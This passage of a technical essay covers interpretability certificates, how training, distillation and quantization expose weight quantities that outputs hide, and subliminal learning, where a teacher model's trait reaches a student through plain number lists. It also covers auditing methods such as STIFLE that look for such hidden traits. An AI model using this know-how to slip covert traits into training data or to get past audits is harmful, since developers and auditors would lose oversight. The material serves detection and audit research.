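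One good example is enough to show that some set of heads suffices, but showing that no smaller set does is a claim of absence, so the investigator has to rule out every smaller set. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 100 interventions were enough to certify that some set of three heads carries the answer in the capitals task. Certifying that no pair does took 331,456 interventions, two for each of the model's 165,600 pairs and the rest for close cases. Across the models where He and colleagues tested every pair, the total ranged from about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions.

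Two interventions per pair are enough. If a pair succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, the probability of two failures in a row is at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, well below the permitted 5 percent. The investigator needs no correction for the number of pairs, because if the claim is false, at least one pair reaches 90 percent, and she can assert the claim only if she wrongly dismisses that pair.

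This shortcut works because nearly all pairs are very far from the threshold. It certifies only that no pair of heads can carry the answer by itself 90 percent of the time, so pairs could still have smaller effects. Certifying that replacing any pair changes fewer than 1 output in 1,000 would take at least 2,995 trials per pair. That comes to about 170 million interventions for the smallest set of pairs tested, in a model with 336 heads, and about 500 million for the largest. Neither total includes sets of three or more heads, or other kinds of components.

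## Opening the system: traces in training, other models and number formats

A probe, an ablation or a certificate describes a network with fixed weights. But developers fine-tune models, train other models on their outputs and convert them to more compact number formats. After any of these steps, a quantity that had no effect on the original model's output can affect later outputs.

### One training step

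Gradient descent, the basic training method, calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight.

At x = 1, the 2×3 and 6×1 networks both give y = 6. Suppose the target is 7, the loss is ½(y − 7)², the learning rate is 0.1, and training can change every weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is y − 7 = −1. Each weight's gradient is this value times the derivative of y with respect to that weight.

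| | 2×3 network | 6×1 network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the incoming weight of h1 (−1 × outgoing weight × x) | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient for the outgoing weight of h1 (−1 × h1) | −2 | −6 |
| New incoming weight of h1 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| New outgoing weight of h1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| New contribution of h1 to y | 7.36 | 9.76 |
| Gradient for the outgoing weight of h2 (−1 × h2) | −2 | −2 |
| New outgoing weight of h2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
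| New contribution of h2 to y | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New y | 7.76 | 10.16 |

The incoming weight and constant of h2 don't move, because their gradients contain its outgoing weight, which is 0 before the step.

After the step, an observer who can only choose x and read y can tell the two networks apart. The unit h2 is also no longer inert. At x = −0.5, where both networks returned 0 before, h2 is 0.5 and y is 0.1.

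The size of h2 also affects how much the training step changes y. If h2's incoming weight and constant had both been 10, h2 would have been 20 at x = 1, and y would still have been 6 before the step. The step would then have given h2 an outgoing weight of 2 and a contribution of 40, and y would have risen to 47.36.

A ReLU unit is silent if its total input is negative, and its output therefore zero, on every training example. The gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are then all zero, so gradient descent leaves the unit unchanged until changes in earlier layers switch it on. By contrast, an active unit with an outgoing weight of zero, like h2, can start to affect the output after a single step.

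### What training preserves

To first order, one step changes the contribution of h1 by the learning rate times the error times w² + a², where w is the incoming weight and a the outgoing one. That sum is 13 for the 2×3 network and 37 for the 6×1 network, which accounts for changes of 1.3 and 3.7. (The remaining 0.06 in each case comes from changing both weights at once.)

Other symmetries survive training. Reordering the units before training gives the same network as reordering them afterward, so a unit's position still leaves no trace. Under plain gradient descent, the same is true of rotating the query and key coordinates of an attention head, because the gradient rotates along with the weights. It is not true under Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, because Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates.

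There are also optimizers whose steps respect rescaling, and *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) mentions several attempts to build them. With such an optimizer, the 2×3 and 6×1 networks would remain indistinguishable after any amount of training. Including training within the boundary therefore reveals a quantity only if the training rule doesn't share the symmetry that hides it. The physics argument placed the same condition on outside observers.

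Gradient descent does almost preserve one quantity that the output never reveals. In the 2×3 network, a times its gradient is 3·(−2) = −6, and w times its gradient is 2·(−3) = −6. The two products are always equal, because rescaling the unit doesn't change the loss. One step changes a² − w² by

−2 × learning rate × (a·gradient of a − w·gradient of w) + (learning rate)² × ((gradient of a)² − (gradient of w)²)

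and the first term is zero. In gradient flow, the idealized case of infinitely small steps, the second term vanishes as well, so a² − w² never changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second term is 0.01·(4 − 9) = −0.05, and a² − w² falls from 5 to 4.95. In the 6×1 network it rises from −35 to −34.65.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived conserved quantities of this kind from three symmetries. If rescaling a unit changes nothing, gradient flow conserves the difference between squared weights, as here. If adding the same number to a group of weights changes nothing, as with the weights that feed a softmax, gradient flow conserves their sum. If multiplying the group by a positive number changes nothing, as happens before some normalization layers, gradient flow conserves its length. Training in finite steps breaks these laws, and weight decay, which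 shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can break them too. The paper also derives equations for how the quantities then drift and confirms them on VGG-16, an image network. When the drift is small, someone who reads the final weights can still recover a fact about the initial ones that no output has revealed.

### Which unit learns the feature

The imbalance a² − w² can also determine which units a trained network relies on. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, considers a network trained to reproduce the output of a single ReLU unit with several inputs. Each unit in the network has a direction, given by its incoming weights, and a coefficient, which is its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. In the main example, eight units start with the same direction and a coefficient of 1/8 each.

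If all eight also have the same imbalance, they stay identical and share the feature equally. Wang then gave one unit an imbalance of +32 and the other seven −32, without changing any unit's initial contribution. That unit turned to match the target and its coefficient went to 1, while the other seven coefficients went to zero. Both networks ended up computing the same function.

This happens because a unit's direction turns at a rate proportional to its outgoing weight divided by the length of its incoming weights. For the splits 2×3 and 6×1, the ratios are 3/2 and 1/6, so the first would turn nine times as fast if the unit had several inputs. The fast unit soon removes most of the error, and the slow units then barely turn because little error is left to drive them.

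In the first trained network, removing any one unit would cut the output by an eighth. In the second, removing the selected unit would eliminate the output, and removing any of the other seven would do nothing. Those seven end up like h2, with outgoing weights near zero and incoming weights of length √32, or about 5.7. Input-output tests cannot distinguish the two networks before or after training, yet the difference in scale determines the result of every ablation.

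Wang proves this when the inputs are normally distributed, the initial direction is within 60 degrees of the target, the imbalance is large enough and the steps are very small. In experiments with two competing features, changing only the scales changed which unit learned which feature. Neither result shows how often scale determines this in a large model.

There is better evidence that scale affects training speed in practical networks. Lebeurrier and colleagues multiply the weights along each path from input to output. The product for the path through h1 is 6 in both the 2×3 and 6×1 networks. Rescaling never changes these products, but it changes how fast training moves them. Their method rescales a network before training so that gradient descent on the weights moves the products approximately as gradient descent on the products themselves would. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the original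 network needed 1.5 times as many epochs (passes through the data) as the rescaled one to reach the same accuracy, although both computed the same function at the start.

### Gradients as measurements

Engineers also use gradients to judge which parts of a finished network matter, for example when they decide which attention heads to remove. In the 2×3 network, the gradients for the weights of h1 are −3 and −2, with a combined length of √13 (about 3.6). For h2 the length is 2. If we multiply the incoming weight and constant of h2 by 10, that length grows to 20, and a ranking by gradient would place h2, which is inert, above h1, which produces the entire output.

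Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much this matters in real models. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c preserves the output, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Kim proves that such rescaling can produce any gradient-based ranking of the heads, provided none of the gradients is zero. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically had only one in common.

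The most extreme result in 14 pruning tests came from a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Two versions with identical predictions had slightly different head rankings, so 4 of the 22 heads to remove differed. After pruning, one version was right 94.84 percent of the time and the other 50.92 percent, which is about chance. Kim chose the scales for this test, and the public models Kim examined needed only mild rescaling, by factors between 0.837 and 1.077, to balance their paired weights. However, rankings and pruning decisions changed even under the mildest rescalings tested.

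This sensitivity lets an investigator read from the gradients how the factor 6 splits, but it may mislead one who wants to know whether a unit matters to the output. Multiplying each weight by its gradient removes the dependence on scale, since 2·(−3) and 6·(−1) are both −6. Kim also tested other remedies, including balancing the paired weights before measuring and ablating the component instead of reading its gradient. Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem, because the function alone determines them.

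### The length of weights before normalization

Doubling all the weights just before a normalization layer doubles the vector the layer receives, and the layer cancels the change (apart from the tiny constant ε). The length ‖w‖ of these weights therefore has no effect on the output, but it controls how fast they change during training.

If the weights are (3, 4), with length 5, and their gradient has length 1, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights because rescaling them doesn't change the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step has length 0.1 and turns the weights by about 0.1/5 = 0.02 radians. If the weights double to (6, 8), the same change in direction requires a step twice as long, so the loss is half as steep and the gradient has length 0.5. The step then has length 0.05 and turns the weights by about 0.05/10 = 0.005 radians, a quarter as much. For a given weight direction,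 the turn is therefore proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate. Researchers call this quantity the effective learning rate.

Each step also makes the weights slightly longer, since a perpendicular step forms the short side of a right triangle. This reduces the effective learning rate. Weight decay makes the weights shorter and raises it again. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derived an exact rule for each step of gradient descent with weight decay:

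new effective rate = B × old effective rate / (1 + (old effective rate)² × G²)

Here G is the length the gradient would have if ‖w‖ were 1, and B depends only on the learning rate η and the weight decay strength λ. The rule uses a slightly adjusted effective rate, η/‖w‖² divided by 1 − ηλ. If η and λ are constant, B is 1/(1 − ηλ)². With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, B is about 1.002, so the effective rate would grow more than sevenfold in 1,000 steps if the gradient were zero.

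Researchers disagree about whether the two forces settle into a stable equilibrium. Earlier work often said they do. Amin and colleagues solved a simple regression model exactly and found that its equilibrium is unstable, so small deviations grow and the effective rate keeps fluctuating. They confirmed the one-step rule in several kinds of network, including GPT-2, but their proof of instability covers only the regression model.

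If the weights become too short, training can fail abruptly. According to Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, halving the length of such weights makes the loss four times as sharply curved in their directions. Gradient descent is stable only while the learning rate times the curvature is at most 2. The curvature equals ρ/‖w‖², where ρ doesn't depend on the length, so the weights must satisfy

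‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 20, the minimum length is 1. In a 187-million-parameter transformer, stronger weight decay made the loss spike more often. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, it did so only when the network had normalization layers. The spikes occurred while the weights stayed below a closely related threshold. A developer who monitors ‖w‖ can therefore detect an approaching failure while the model's outputs still look normal.

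### Traces in another model

A model's hidden quantities can also affect another model trained on its outputs. Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but is never given the instruction. It still often names cats when asked for its favorite animal.

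The running example, without h2, shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the network has a second output, z = h1, that nobody uses. At x = 1, y is 6 and z is 2. The teacher is a copy whose incoming weight is 2.3 instead of 2, so its y is 6.9 and its z is 2.3. The student starts as a copy of the original network and trains only on the teacher's z. Its error is 2 − 2.3 = −0.3, so one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its incoming weight to 2.03. This also raises its y to 6.09, closer to the teacher's 6.9, even though the student didn't train on y.

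A second student has the same y before the update, so reading only y cannot distinguish it from the first, but it has z = −h1. Its z is −2, the error is −4.3, and the gradient for its incoming weight is −4.3 × (−1) = 4.3. The weight falls to 1.57 and y falls to 4.71, away from the teacher.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the general version for a single step on a single example. Cloud and colleagues had proved that a small enough step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. Real training takes thousands of steps, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the gradient alignment persists in a network that learns to classify digits from outputs unrelated to the digits. But a step toward the teacher may be too small to produce a visible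 preference, so Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict which traits will appear.

### Competing explanations

For language models, the explanations conflict. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's instruction acts mostly like one fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own learned direction removed more than half of the preference. They also found that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

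Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a vector only in students whose teachers had been steered with one. Students whose teachers had been given a written instruction acquired the preference without the vector. They think the link between an animal and the numbers is an accident of the weights, which the student can pick up only because its own weights share that accident. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on meaning. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the noise was the only cause.

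Nief and colleagues attribute the transfer to the training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's capacity depends on a number called the rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts several of these claims. It reports transfer when all the weights were trained with plain gradient descent, so neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary. A shared starting point isn't necessary either, but it helps a great deal. Among students that started from the teacher's own model, 97 percent ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. With different initial weights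 and a different order of training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. A few clear positive cases are enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. However, most of this work used a model with only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

They also found that part of the signal lay in how often the teacher began an answer with each number. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer survived in the small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in larger OLMo models. In earlier experiments on bigger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. So in some models, counting the numbers and comparing the counts with those of an unmodified model would reveal that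 something had changed, though not what.

### How fragile the effect is

The transfer depends heavily on the system prompt, the trait and the model. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With the same system prompt as in training, the fine-tuned model's answers mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time at the best rank, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned model's figure fell to 12.9 percent. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one of three models.

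When a preference fails to transfer to a student model, the cause may be the training setup more than the model. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for good training settings, used three times as many examples, and raised the target preference in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to nearly 100 percent. An auditor who fine-tunes one student and sees no change therefore can't rule out transfer under other training setups.

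She may also have tested the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one matching the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

Training data can contain a trace of the teacher's trait even if the student develops no new preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for the instruction that best explains a set of outputs. The method approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from numbers that had barely changed the behavior of two Llama students.

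### Finding a trait nobody has named

An auditor usually doesn't know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called STIFLE. The same teacher model generates data for several unrelated tasks, and the auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. Skills differ from task to task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in nearly the same way every time. STIFLE therefore looks for the weight change that is most consistent across tasks, even if it is small.

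Suppose three fine-tuning runs change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 10, 6 and 2 along a skill's direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the average points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, and the result points almost entirely toward the trait. (The full method also accounts for correlations between directions.)

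Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent than any skill, the tasks don't require the trait, and the remaining changes are unrelated from task to task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered animal preferences without the trait being specified in advance. Amplifying the direction it found made the model mention the animal in answers on other subjects, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies a trait from a single student's LoRA correction, using directions for individual words computed from the base model.

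STIFLE is better at finding a trait than at ruling one out. It returns a direction whether or not a trait exists. If exaggerating that direction changes nothing, Egan and colleagues conclude that the student has acquired no trait that meets their assumptions. They regard a trait that transfers inconsistently as mostly harmless, since it won't appear reliably. That seems too optimistic, because a trait that appears only on one kind of task can still do damage there. The auditor also needs the base model's weights and a teacher from which she can generate as much data as she wants.

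### Number formats and hardware

The proofs that rescaling preserves a network's function assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding has the largest effect in quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight as a small whole number times a fixed step. Suppose a format can hold only whole numbers. The 2×3 and 6×1 networks fit exactly and still give y = 6 at x = 1. The version with two weights of √6, or about 2.45, computes the same function before conversion, but both weights then round to 2, so y becomes 4.

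An inert unit can leave a trace in this way too. An 8-bit format may store each weight as a whole number of steps from −127 to 127, with the step set so that the largest weight in a layer just fits. In the 2×3 network, the largest incoming weight is 2, so the format stores it exactly. Multiplying the incoming weight and constant of h2 by 100 leaves y the same before conversion but increases the step to 100/127, or about 0.79. The incoming weight of h1 is then 2.54 steps, which rounds to 3 steps, or 2.36, and y at x = 1 becomes 7.09. In a 4-bit format with whole numbers from −7 to 7, the step would be 14.3, the incoming weight of h1 would round to zero, and y would be zero for every x. Using a separate step for each unit would prevent this, since scaling h2 would then not change how the format stores the weights of h1.

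Engineers use the same freedom to reduce the damage from quantization. Kim notes that a 2019 method by Nagel and colleagues evens out the ranges of the weights in neighboring layers, and that later compression methods shift scale from activations into weights or rotate the internal vectors. Each of these changes preserves the function in exact arithmetic and matters only because the model is then quantized. The effect of the choice of scale on a particular model depends on its weights and the number format, so it has to be measured on the converted model.

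Ordinary floating-point numbers also round, though much more finely. If a unit's incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, their product is exactly 6. With three significant digits, dividing the incoming weight by 7 gives 0.286 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 7 gives 21, and their product, 6.006, rounds to 6.01. The order of the units can also matter, because it can change the order in which their outputs are added. At the same precision, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

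Because of rounding, a sum can depend slightly on the order in which its terms are added, and that order may vary between processors or with the number of requests a processor handles at once. Two runs of the same weights can therefore give slightly different probabilities, and if two words are nearly tied, the most probable word may change. An investigator who tests for an exact zero effect needs to know how large these differences are, or she may mistake them for the effect of an ablation. Rounding can also erase a trace, such as the slight effect that the length of a language model's final vector has on its output probabilities.

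### Deployments that stay closed

Some systems never undergo any of these changes. A network that controls a machine in a factory may run for years with the same weights, processor and number format, without anyone collecting its outputs as training data. It then doesn't matter that h2 would acquire an outgoing weight after one more training step. Rounding still occurs, but the investigator can test the converted network on the processor that will run it. A finding that h2 has no effect there remains true as long as these conditions stay the same.

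A public chatbot is much harder to close off. Its developer can freeze the weights, but anyone can save the text it produces and train another model on it. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that transfer would be strongest to models that share its starting weights. If the weights are secret, only the developer can train such models, so it has considerable control over this transfer, but it loses that control once the weights are public.

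Anyone who relies on the system staying closed therefore needs evidence that it will, such as a record of which weights are running, what number format they use and who may train on the outputs. Fine-tuning the model, training another model on its outputs or converting it to a new format requires new tests, even if the model answered every earlier test correctly.
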